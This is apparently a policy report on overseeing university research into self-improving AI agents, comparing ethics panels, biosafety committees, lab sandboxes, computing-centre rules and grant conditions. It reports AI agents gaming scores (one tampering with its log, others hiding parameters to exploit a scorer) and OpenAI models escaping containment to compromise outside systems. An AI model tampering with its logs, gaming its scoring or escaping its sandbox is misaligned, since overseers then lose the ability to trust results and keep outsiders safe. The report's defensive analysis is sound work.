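> The team will let a language-model agent rewrite its own scaffold for 100 rounds, keep the versions that do well on programming tasks, and publish the method. The model's weights will not change. Other people could use the method to build agents that attack computer systems. Researchers should publish enough for others to check a result without giving attackers a working tool, so the team will publish its results and a record of every change the agent kept. It will release working code only after two outside security researchers have tried to misuse it. Someone could also rely on an agent that earned its score by cheating. An agent should not control the test it has to pass, so the team will keep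 the scoring program on a separate machine, read the winning agent's code, and retest that agent on tasks that were not used to select it. During the experiment, the agent could damage systems outside the laboratory. An agent should have only the access its task requires, so the team will run it in a sandbox that connects only to the company supplying the model, with a spending limit that the agent cannot change.

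Strictly speaking, the last paragraph does not belong in an ESR statement, because Stanford's Ethics and Society Review assigns harm during the research to the IRB and only harm after it to the ESR. This works well enough when the people at risk during a study are its participants. An experiment with a sandboxed coding agent has no participants, so if the agent broke into somebody's server halfway through the run, neither committee would have considered that risk. A university that copied the ESR for this kind of research would need to change that rule.

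The statement also has no stopping rule, which a good panel would notice. The panel could ask what would make the team halt the run before round 100, who can halt it, and whether that person is available at night. It could also ask whether the team would pause the run after a sudden jump in the score, like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that tampered with its log, until someone had read the code. A promise to pause whenever the agent edits its own logging code would be a much better answer than "We will monitor the agent", because someone could check afterwards whether the team kept the promise.

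To check the agent's access, the panel could ask whether the sandbox contains any passwords that work elsewhere on campus and whether the agent can download software. It should also ask whether the team may loosen these limits later without returning to the panel, because reviewers see the plan before the first round, and a team whose agent gets stuck will be tempted to give it internet access.

The panel could ask who decides whether to release the code when the two security researchers disagree, and what finding would lead the team to withhold it. It could also ask which parts of the code the decision covers, since in a system like *Hyperagents* the part that proposes improvements may be more useful to an outsider than the finished agent.

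Some of the panel's usual questions would not suit this experiment. Bias is its most common concern, but asking whether the data represents minority groups makes little sense when the data consists of programming exercises. The experiment also would not obviously treat any group worse than others. A more relevant question is whether the test tasks represent the work that people will give the agent. The panel's experience with misuse and job losses would apply more directly. A panel with limited time, trained on past ESR cases, might spend its one page of comments on fairness and never ask about the sandbox.

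### Should the panel be able to say no?

The ESR's founders want review to be a conversation with researchers. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who helped start it, calls it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". The argument is that researchers who see the panel as an obstacle will write whatever gets them past it. One earth scientist described an exchange that went well. The panel asked how the team would share its sea-level findings with nearby Indigenous communities, the team explained why the question rested on a misunderstanding of how sea level works, and the panel accepted the explanation. The researcher thought a bureaucratic process would have demanded an answer anyway. But the collaborative model does not guarantee a good conversation. An engineer who went through several rounds with the same panel found the last one to be busywork.

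Some researchers also had reasons to oppose a veto. One engineer feared that funding decisions would be based on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Another argued that ethically troubling questions may be the ones that most need study. A medical researcher doubted that a panel should have much authority if it suffers no consequences when a project it approved goes wrong.

Supporters of a veto reply that researchers are poor judges of their own work. Another earth scientist said investigators are often not qualified to weigh the harms against the benefits, and that a body of experts with real power protects both them and the public. Nobody in the survey disagreed more than mildly with letting the ESR reject an especially problematic proposal. Of the 16 interviewees, 11 agreed at least to some extent, although five of them wanted discussion first. At least one panel member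 had wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues themselves worry that too gentle a review could become "ethicswashing", a show of ethics that changes nothing. The Zurich study on Reddit showed how easily researchers can ignore an advisory committee.

There is better evidence on what researchers do once reviewers can no longer influence whether their paper is accepted. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns and that were rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 that the authors later released again. Of these, 217 had no visible change in response to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 17% had changes to the methods or procedures in question. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their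 scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. Conference reviewers also see projects only after the experiments are finished, when changes are hard to make. The ESR reviews projects before they begin, but it loses its leverage over researchers once HAI has paid out the grant. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for annual updates on the original statement, but Stanford HAI's 2026 call requires only a final report on findings, impact and future plans, which doesn't have to cover whether the team kept its ESR promises.

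For self-improving agents, a panel's power to refuse a project makes most sense when it rests on facts someone can check, such as whether the sandbox has an internet connection. Nobody can check a prediction about what a company will do with the method in five years, so a panel that blocked projects on that basis would mostly be enforcing its guesses. A funder could pay in two instalments and release the second only once the team has shown that it kept its promises. That would give the panel's advice some force without a veto, but only over teams that need the money, since a group that can pay for its own access to a model doesn't have to go through the panel.

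## Could biosafety committees and dual-use policy be a model?

Biosafety review is based on the hazard an experiment creates, so it can cover research without human subjects. It also lets a university committee refuse a project, which Stanford's panel cannot do. The system grew out of concerns about gene splicing, which biologists discussed at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in 1975. A year later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring the institutions it funded to set up biosafety committees, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. By 1979, US health agencies had also defined four safety levels for laboratories.

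### From organism to containment level

The current NIH guidelines (2024) require a committee of at least five people who together can judge the safety of genetic research. At least two members, such as local public-health officials, must have no other tie to the university and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members may not review projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest.

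A researcher starts by looking up the organism's risk group:

- Group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults.
- Group 2 causes disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
- Group 3 causes serious or lethal disease for which a treatment may exist.
- Group 4 causes serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment.

The risk group suggests a containment level from 1 to 4. Level 1 work is done on an ordinary laboratory bench with basic hygiene, and Level 4 staff often wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The researcher may then raise or lower the level depending on the procedure. Dengue virus belongs to Group 2 and researchers may grow it at Level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it. The committee must approve the assessment for any experiment that needs its permission. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective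 process", so two committees could reasonably disagree.

How much permission an experiment needs depends on its type.

| Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need against it | The committee and NIH's director approve it first, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| Cloning the gene for an extremely lethal toxin, such as botulinum | The committee and NIH's policy office approve it first |
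| Putting engineered genes into volunteers | The committee and all other responsible authorities approve it first |
| Using a Group 3 virus to carry new genes | The committee approves it first |
| Creating genetically modified mice that need only Level 1 | The researcher notifies the committee when work starts |
| Work that NIH's director has found to pose no significant risk | Nothing |

If a university breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other genetic research there. It can also require the university to get NIH's approval in advance for such projects. If a university receives NIH money for this kind of research, the rules also cover experiments there that NIH does not fund, so a violation in a privately funded project can lead to colleagues losing their NIH funding.

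NIH is rewriting these rules. It announced a programme to modernise biosafety oversight in September 2025 and published a draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), in August 2026. Comments closed on 19 October. The new policy will take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the 2024 guidelines still apply in December 2026.

The draft extends oversight from genetic engineering to biohazards in general, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease, but it no longer covers modified plants. One committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments on behalf of the rest (NIH, 2026). Universities would also have to post every incident report on a public website, even for minor accidents that they need not report to NIH.

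### Dual-use policy after the 2025 order

Biosafety committees mainly try to prevent accidents. Dual-use policy covers well-intentioned research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm, so it addresses some of the downstream risk that IRBs have to ignore.

The US policy of May 2024 put research in its first category if it involved a listed biological agent and could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine listed outcomes, such as making the agent easier to transmit or harder to treat. The university reviewed that research. The second category covered experiments that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Those experiments also needed review by the federal department funding them.

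The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Its list of outcomes resembled those in earlier policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Unlike those policies, it also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal money.

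The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it escape immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy applies to biological agents in general rather than to a fixed list.

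Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal might qualify. If it might, a university review body with at least five expert members helps them assess the risks and write a safety plan. A single federal panel then advises the funder, normally within 90 days. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work did not qualify. If a project unexpectedly turns out to qualify, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

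As of December 2026, this policy is officially in force, but many of the bodies and rules it depends on are new or missing. The government was supposed to set up the federal panel by 18 October, and universities have until mid-January to form their review bodies. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, and there was no sign of those by early December.

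Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, counts 40 projects that the delay has kept on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The report quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease.

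The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. A team without such an entity could therefore run an agent that improves its own ability to design viruses, and the ban would apply only once someone proposed to make one of those viruses.

### How well the committees perform

Much of what the public knows about failures at biosafety committees comes from outsiders who asked for documents. NIH's guidelines require universities to supply committee minutes on request. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, sent requests to several hundred committees. Many could not produce proper minutes, and some had hardly met.

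The same group uncovered the best-known failure to report an accident. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the bacterium. The university knew by April 2006 but told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) only a year later, after the Sunshine Project requested its records. The CDC stopped the university's work on the most dangerous pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine in 2008. The fine came under a separate law on dangerous pathogens, since NIH enforces its guidelines through grants rather than fines.

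A more recent case of late reporting began in December 2019, when an air hose came loose from the breathing equipment of a trainee working with an engineered bird-flu virus at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH guidelines require immediate notice of a possible exposure in a Level 3 laboratory, but NIH heard about the incident two months later, the journalist Alison Young reported in 2023.

These cases show that committees can fail badly, but not how often. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* notes that few countries require laboratories to report infections among their staff, so nobody can estimate the true number, though the United States has a formal system for its most dangerous pathogens. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of US institutions, respondents indicated that larger biosafety teams had more effective ways of reporting violations. This is plausible, but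 the institutions were describing themselves, and those that pay for large teams may also take safety more seriously in other ways.

Workload may matter too. Stanford's 2008 talk announcement, *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, linked doubts about the committees to rapid growth in high-containment laboratories and dual-use research. Research on self-improving agents is growing even faster, and a new committee would have no experienced staff.

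Since 1 June 2025, NIH has published the names of biosafety committee members and expected universities to post the committees' minutes online. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists one meeting a month from that June to the following March. Outsiders can now check whether a committee meets without requesting its minutes and waiting for them, though minutes are weaker evidence of how well it judged a project. An AI committee could adopt this rule from its first meeting with almost no extra work.

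### Four levels for self-improving agents

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, aims to set risk thresholds for AI systems that improve themselves. It describes broad agreement that such systems need oversight but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

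Configurations are a sensible starting point for a university because a reviewer can check them before the experiment runs. A simple scheme might ask three questions:

1. Can the agent change its model's weights as well as its scaffold?
2. Can it reach people or computers outside the experiment, apart from the company that supplies its model?
3. Do its changes take effect before a person has approved them?

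Every project starts at Level 1 and moves up one level for each "yes". No authority has adopted such a scheme, so the examples and requirements below are illustrative.

| Level | Example | What the university would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent edits its scaffold in a sandbox, and a researcher approves each edit | Notice to the committee when work starts |
| 2 | The same agent, but its edits take effect automatically | Committee approval first, a written stopping rule, and a scoring program that the agent cannot change |
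| 3 | An agent that edits its scaffold automatically and also sends emails to strangers | The Level 2 requirements, plus approval by the IT security office, a contact for people it affects, and incident reports within 24 hours |
| 4 | An agent that retrains its own model automatically and has open internet access | The Level 3 requirements, plus approval by a national body |

Changing weights raises the level partly because reviewers cannot read the changes. A team that holds the weights can also keep running the agent, because no outside supplier can cut it off. Outside access creates most of the danger during the run. Human approval matters because someone who read each edit would have had a good chance of noticing when one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents tampered with its log. The system's main experiment ran for 80 rounds, which is a manageable amount of reading, although people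 who approve dozens of harmless edits may stop looking closely.

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be at Level 2. It changed only its scaffold and ran in a sandbox, but its edits took effect without anyone approving each one. Hope, the Moscow agent, would be at Level 3. It also didn't change its model's weights, but it talked to the public and decided for itself which suggestions to act on. Its stop command and spending limit would not lower its level, because a committee would want those safeguards for a Level 3 experiment.

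*Hyperagents* would also be rated Level 2, which seems too low for agents that could rewrite their own improvement procedure. A committee could raise the project to Level 3, as a biosafety committee can require more containment for dengue in animals than in a dish. The committee would need to give its reasons in writing, or researchers would soon regard the levels as arbitrary.

A committee would also need to exempt some experiments from registration, such as a chatbot that rereads its draft but makes no lasting change to itself. It could borrow the idea of letting one qualified member approve routine Level 2 projects. Otherwise, a computer science department with twenty similar experiments might wait months for a meeting.

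### What does not carry over from biology

NIH assigns known viruses to risk groups, but nobody has a comparable list of AI agents, and hundreds of new ones would appear before such a list was finished. Supporters of the biosafety model can answer that a list of configurations would do instead, and that the US government has moved away from lists of pathogens in its own dual-use policy. But that move made the rules vaguer, and even Lipsitch, who wanted stricter oversight, is unhappy with the result. The three questions about AI agents, by contrast, have fairly clear answers.

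They leave out how capable the agent is, whereas a biosafety committee considers which virus is involved when it sets a containment level. A weak model with internet access may do little damage, while a very strong one might find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI tried to define a dangerous level of self-improvement by its results. One of its tests was whether AI could produce a "generational" model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company defined neither a generation nor "several months", and proposes halting once a model can complete tasks of a set length half the time. A committee could use such a measure to raise a project's containment level, but someone would have to choose the cut-off. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*,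 argues that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, so the choice would involve a good deal of guesswork.

An agent's abilities can also change suddenly when its developers replace the underlying model. A newer Claude model raised the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent by almost ten percentage points but did not help the starting agent. A committee could not have predicted both results from the new model alone, because the effect depended on each agent's scaffold.

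NIH warns that genetic sequences can be more dangerous in combination than the organisms they came from, and tells biosafety committees to take this into account. An AI committee could likewise treat a new model as a new organism and require a fresh assessment before a team switches to it. This would inconvenience researchers who want to use each new release, so a short test in the sandbox might be a fair compromise.

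Copying is a harder problem, because once a team publishes a scaffold, anyone with a computer and access to a suitable model can run it at whatever containment level they like. Working with a dangerous virus, by contrast, takes materials, equipment and skill, and a locked laboratory can keep the virus in. Supporters can reply that containment levels are meant to make the experiment itself safe, and that dual-use policy is meant to deal with what happens afterwards. US policy lets reviewers attach conditions to publication, such as requiring researchers to tell a journal about the risks before submitting the paper.

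But dual-use policy would be difficult to copy for software. Designing a dangerous organism on a computer is a separate step from making it, and the 2026 policy bans the making. The published code of a self-improving agent is already the working agent, so a comparable ban would have to stop people from writing or sharing code, which the biological policy mostly avoids.

The AI version would also lack an agency like NIH, which classifies organisms, decides the hardest cases, collects accident reports and can take away a university's funding. No AI body does all of this for university research, so a team with a Level 4 project would have nowhere to send its application. The Institute for Security and Technology is working on thresholds with companies, evaluators and government safety bodies, but it cannot make a university follow them. A national AI body would have to revise its rules faster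 than NIH, whose last two amendments took effect in April 2019 and September 2024.

Supporters can fairly say that NIH built its system in stages too, forming an advisory committee on gene splicing in 1974 and publishing its first guidelines two years later. Universities could also start before any AI body exists. NIH lets biosafety committees take on other work, and most already review some dangerous biological research that NIH does not require them to review. A university could give its committee the Level 2 and Level 3 projects if it added a security engineer and someone who had built agents, since a virologist is unlikely to know whether a sandbox is secure. But a university that did nothing would lose no funding, and its researchers could start their experiments sooner.

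## What safety rules can a laboratory set for agents that run code?

A laboratory can set rules for its own experiments without waiting for a committee or a national body. Researchers who build self-improving agents already describe the precautions they take in their papers, but each team chooses its own.

Four projects show how much these choices differ. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent, built mainly at the University of Bristol, that edits its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes from the University of British Columbia and its partners. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends that design so that an agent can learn by comparing several past attempts. One lead author is at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and another gives an email address at the Technical University of Munich.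 *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), which has no university affiliation, describes a research agent, run from a laptop and a cloud account, that can propose changes to its own prompts and tools.

### What each precaution prevents

The most basic precaution is to run the agent's commands in an isolated container, so that a mistaken deletion destroys only the container's files. If the container needs files from the host computer, the team can make them read-only. Cutting off network access prevents the agent from downloading malicious software, sending data out or reaching other machines. Passwords and access keys should also stay outside the container, because an agent that finds them can act in their owners' names.

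An agent that uses a commercial model can run its code in a container without network access, because the program that calls the model stays outside the container and passes in only the commands to run. Ganesan's agents used Anthropic's Claude in containers that had no network access by default. Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had "limited network access", but they don't say which connections remained open, which a reviewer would want to know.

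Other precautions protect the score. Ganesan splits the system into a part the agent may edit and a "kernel" it may not. The kernel holds the scoring programs, the budget and the history of changes. It rejects any proposed edit that would change even one byte of its own files, and it scores each solution in a separate container.

This prevents tampering, but agents can still exploit a badly written rule. Ganesan reports four such cases, most within a single round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. After two and a half minutes, an agent reported a network with a single adjustable number. It had moved four others into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes or final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading what agents write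 about their work can therefore catch exploits with little effort, though it would miss any that the agents don't mention.

A laboratory can also have a person review results that look too good. The Infinity Machine holds back any change to itself that raises its score by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, until a person has looked at it. This rule has had little testing so far. Only one self-written change went through the full set of checks, and its gain of 0.017 was too small to trigger the review. The kernel rejected that change because it made the agent 2.02 times as expensive to run, above the limit of 1.5.

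Limits on time and money stop an agent that gets stuck or keeps starting new work. The Bristol team cancelled any attempt at a problem after five minutes and capped the cost at $10 per problem, but 15 rounds still cost about $7,000, so a laboratory also needs a limit on the total. Ganesan added a limit for each run, $4 by default, after one agent spent $7.15 in 40 minutes and pushed a session budgeted at $10 to $13.88.

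Finally, a record of every change lets people find out what went wrong and restore an earlier version. Robeyns and colleagues added a web page that shows each action as it happens and an "overseer", a second language model that checks the agent every 30 seconds by default and can cancel its work. However, the agent could rewrite the overseer too. Half of an agent's rating depended on low cost and speed, so it could in principle have scored higher by running fewer checks. The team does not report that this happened, but an overseer should be outside the agent's control.

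The table compares what the four papers report. A team may have taken a precaution without mentioning it.

| Precaution | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University authors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolated container | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes, a new one for each run |
| Network | Not reported | Limited | None | Off by default |
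| Protection of host files | Not reported | Agent cannot modify the host | Read-only | Read-only |
| Credentials out of reach | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Protected grading | Not reported | Outer program runs the tests | Agents cannot see the private tests | Separate container and hidden tests |
| Time limit | 5 minutes per problem | Yes, length not given | Not reported | About an hour per run |
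| Spending limit | $10 per problem | Not reported | Fixed number of tests | $4 per run, plus a session budget |
| Record of changes | Yes, with a live view | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a way to undo them |
| Human review of unusual gains | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

The only project with no university involved has the most reported precautions. It is also one of the newest, so its developer could learn from earlier projects, and one example does not show that universities are careless. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a container, but did not search the logs systematically for them.

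### What universities require

Most university rules on AI agents come from the centres that run shared supercomputers. The centres mainly want to stop agents from deleting other people's data or slowing the machines down, but some of their rules also affect self-improving agents, almost by accident.

The strictest of these rules is the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, which prohibits any workflow in which an agent repeatedly acts without human approval until it reaches a goal. Its first example is an agent that "modifies code, executes it, evaluates the results, and repeats the process". This describes the Darwin Gödel Machine well. The policy does not count instructions telling the agent to behave as human oversight, and it has no exception for research on agents.

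According to the summary in the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, an agent may run commands on university machines if the user reviews and approves them. Repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment this way would require thousands of approvals. The same policy allows researchers to train and fine-tune models, so a fixed script that repeatedly trained a model on its own answers would apparently be acceptable, as long as the model could not run commands itself. The policy seems to allow some experiments that change a model's weights while banning many that change only the scaffold.

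Other centres allow agents but make the user responsible for them. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* warns, "You are accountable for everything your agent does under your account", and requires users to set time limits for any substantial job. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* tells users to "Run agents in a sandbox or container where possible" and forbids personal accounts and access keys for work on its cluster. In Finland, Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* asks people to tell staff which agents they use and how, and warns, "There are no officially approved ways to use AI agents on Aalto systems."

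The University of Southern California has built some of its rules into the machines. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes a program that checks each command that two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, propose to run. It allows the command, blocks it or asks the user, and records the answer. Staff tested the program on hundreds of made-up commands and the agents in more than sixty realistic situations. This is much better than a written request to be careful, although CARC acknowledges that "a user can still install their own copy" of Codex without these restrictions.

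IT departments have also restricted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take over many tasks on a person's computer and needs broad access to do so. In *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* (March 2026), the Chinese University of Hong Kong told users not to install it on machines connected to the campus network. The University of Central Florida's *AI Guidance* lists it as "not approved for use on any university systems". UCLA Health's *Note on Agentic AI Tools* extends the restriction to similar agents from large AI companies.

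The University of Helsinki (2026) has the rule that comes closest to a licence for agent research. On 7 May it banned OpenClaw and similar agents from its centrally managed devices, but the dean of science can permit them for AI research. The researcher must isolate the environment, create special accounts with limited rights, and use data that is "either entirely open or synthetic". These conditions would suit most experiments on coding agents, but they do not cover how the agent is scored, how much it may spend or who can stop it.

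None of these rules requires a principal investigator, the researcher in charge of a project, to sign a safety protocol for an agent experiment. Helsinki's permission could easily become such a protocol if the application had to describe the scoring and the stopping rule.

### What OpenAI changed after its agents got out

Containers can fail. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure how dangerous the models could be, so an ordinary university coding experiment should be less risky, although a computer science department has far fewer security staff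 than OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI announced that it would separate riskier jobs from the internet, remove vulnerable shared services and reduce accounts' permanent access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the end of internet access during that training.

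OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must end within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

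These measures are only weeks or months old, and OpenAI's earlier controls had also looked adequate until they failed. Still, a university laboratory could copy several of them cheaply. It could start every experiment without internet access and have the host computer end the run if the agent tries a forbidden connection. It could also set a limit on how long stopping an agent may take and practise by stopping a harmless job, with one person giving the order to stop and another noting when the last command runs. If the agent uses a commercial model, the drill should include cancelling the access key for that model, because a second copy of the agent might be running on another machine.

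The documentation rule would also suit a university. A team could write two pages on why it believes its container is secure and update them before it changes the model or gives the agent new tools. Their value would depend on whether anyone outside the team read them.

### Who would enforce the rules?

The investigator knows the experiment best, so they are the obvious first choice to decide when to stop a run. Existing rules also mostly rely on individual responsibility. The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, base this responsibility partly on a law about electronic transactions. But making someone responsible for damage does not ensure that they prevent it, and an investigator who wants a result may be slow to stop a promising run.

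Informal safety rules can fail, as an accident in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University showed. In January 2010, a graduate student there lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. His supervisors believed they had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but they had given it only verbally, and the students had made about 10 grams. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the university had no system for making sure people knew about the limit and followed it. An agent's spending limit has the same weakness if a research group only agrees on it in a meeting, but not if a program outside the agent's control enforces it.

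A department or faculty could approve experiments, as Helsinki's dean does for OpenClaw. It can refuse a colleague's request but probably has nobody to check the container afterwards.

IT security and computing centres have more practical power. Arizona's staff can end a suspicious job before they know what the user intended. Virginia Tech ARC's *Acceptable Use Policy* lets staff kill jobs without warning and, for repeated abuse, suspend or permanently revoke accounts. These offices also understand networks and passwords. But their main duty is to protect the university's systems, so they may ban an experiment that a small adjustment would make safe. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Secure Computing Academic Freedom Final Report* gives an example from the University of Colorado, where a campus security standard prohibited outdated software. Researchers would have needed an exception to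 repeat published computational studies with the original programs.

Safety offices for chemicals and lasers are a better model for inspections. US workplace rules require laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written safety plan, name a chemical hygiene officer and identify work that needs prior approval. The national laser standard, ANSI Z136.1, calls for a safety officer wherever people use the two most dangerous classes of laser. That officer can stop unsafe work but does not have to judge whether the research is worth doing. Many powerful lasers also have an interlock that cuts the beam when someone opens the door, much as OpenAI's system stops a job that reaches the internet.

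An AI safety officer could work similarly by keeping a register of agent experiments, checking the container before the first run and watching a stop drill. The officer would need to understand software security and inspect rented computers remotely instead of visiting a room. The officer's legal authority would also be weaker, because chemical safety officers get much of theirs from laws that protect workers, while an escaped agent is more likely to harm people outside the laboratory. A university would have to create that authority through its own policy.

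Someone would also have to act on the safety officer's findings. In December 2008, a chemical fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, fatally burned Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant who was not wearing a lab coat. University inspectors had noted missing lab coats in the same laboratory about two months earlier. For AI agents, the simplest arrangement would be for the investigator to sign the protocol, the safety officer to check it, and the computing centre to refuse to start the job until both had done so.

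### Where laboratory rules stop

The computing centre has that power only over its own machines. It may never learn of a researcher who rents a cloud computer with a personal card. Such work can be cheap. Ganesan used the Infinity Machine on fourteen problems in six days for about $180 in model fees.

Projects shared with companies are another gap. One of the three people behind the Bristol agent worked at a company, iGent AI, and the lead author listed both a university affiliation and an iGent AI email address. If a university's rules apply only to its own staff and computers, the partners can run the riskier part of an experiment at the company.

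The biggest gap in laboratory rules is that they do not cover how others use published results. Ganesan's system, the Infinity Machine, uses a rule from the Darwin Gödel Machine to choose which earlier solution to build on, and it lets the agent edit its own improvement procedure, as *Hyperagents* does. This use was beneficial, as the system improved on the published record for four open problems in quantum information, but a laboratory rule in Vancouver would not have applied even if the use had been harmful.

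A published scaffold can also work with models that the laboratory never used in its safety checks. Liu and colleagues developed a scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then connected it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without further changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 75% on 60 software problems with this scaffold, compared with 45% with the original one. Liu and colleagues call for "a fresh review of the execution boundary" before anyone uses such an agent outside a similar sandbox. Their code is public, and people who download it do not have to arrange that review.

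A laboratory can make rules about what it releases. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish their system with a sandbox switched on by default. This should protect careless users, but not users who deliberately switch it off.

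## Could US research grants carry conditions on this work?

A grant agency has leverage over universities that a laboratory safety officer lacks, because it can withhold money. For computer science in the United States, the obvious agency is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The University of California alone received about $560 million from NSF in fiscal 2025. Every recipient must accept NSF's terms, which already cover flood insurance and foreign drones, so a rule on self-improving agents would not seem unusual.

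### Where a condition can attach

The table lists the stages of an award, from the call for proposals to the researcher's next application. The middle column draws mainly on NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions*, and the suggestions in the right column are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens now | What NSF could add for self-improving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | NSF says what it wants to fund and can set extra instructions and review criteria | A required safety plan |
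| Proposal | The researcher ticks boxes on a cover sheet, and the university certifies that it follows certain policies | A box for self-improving agents |
| Merit review | Outside experts assess the proposal and a programme officer recommends whether to fund it | A reviewer who understands sandboxes |
| Award | The university accepts the terms | A specific safety condition |
| Annual report | The researcher describes progress | A list of incidents and changes to the safety plan |
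| Suspension or termination | NSF can stop an award for reasons that include noncompliance and misconduct | A power to halt only the risky experiment |
| Close-out and next proposal | A researcher who applies again describes the results of a recent award | A statement on whether the team kept the condition |

The call for proposals is the easiest place to start, because conditions there affect only the applicants to one programme. In 2023, for example, the call for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme required rigorous evidence for any claim that a team's system met a safety specification. A call could also set a standard for how the team runs its experiments.

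NSF can also impose a condition on a single project. Around 2005, it required a new engineering centre for synthetic biology to study the social side of its work, which its proposal had left out. David Guston, who directed a centre on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, recounts this in *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023).

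NSF keeps some leverage after an award starts. It funds some grants in yearly increments, and the next increment depends on satisfactory progress and approved reports. Even after a grant closes, researchers who apply again must describe the NSF award from the past five years most closely related to the new proposal. Stanford's panel, by contrast, has little leverage over a team once the university has paid out the grant.

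### A law that already asks for this

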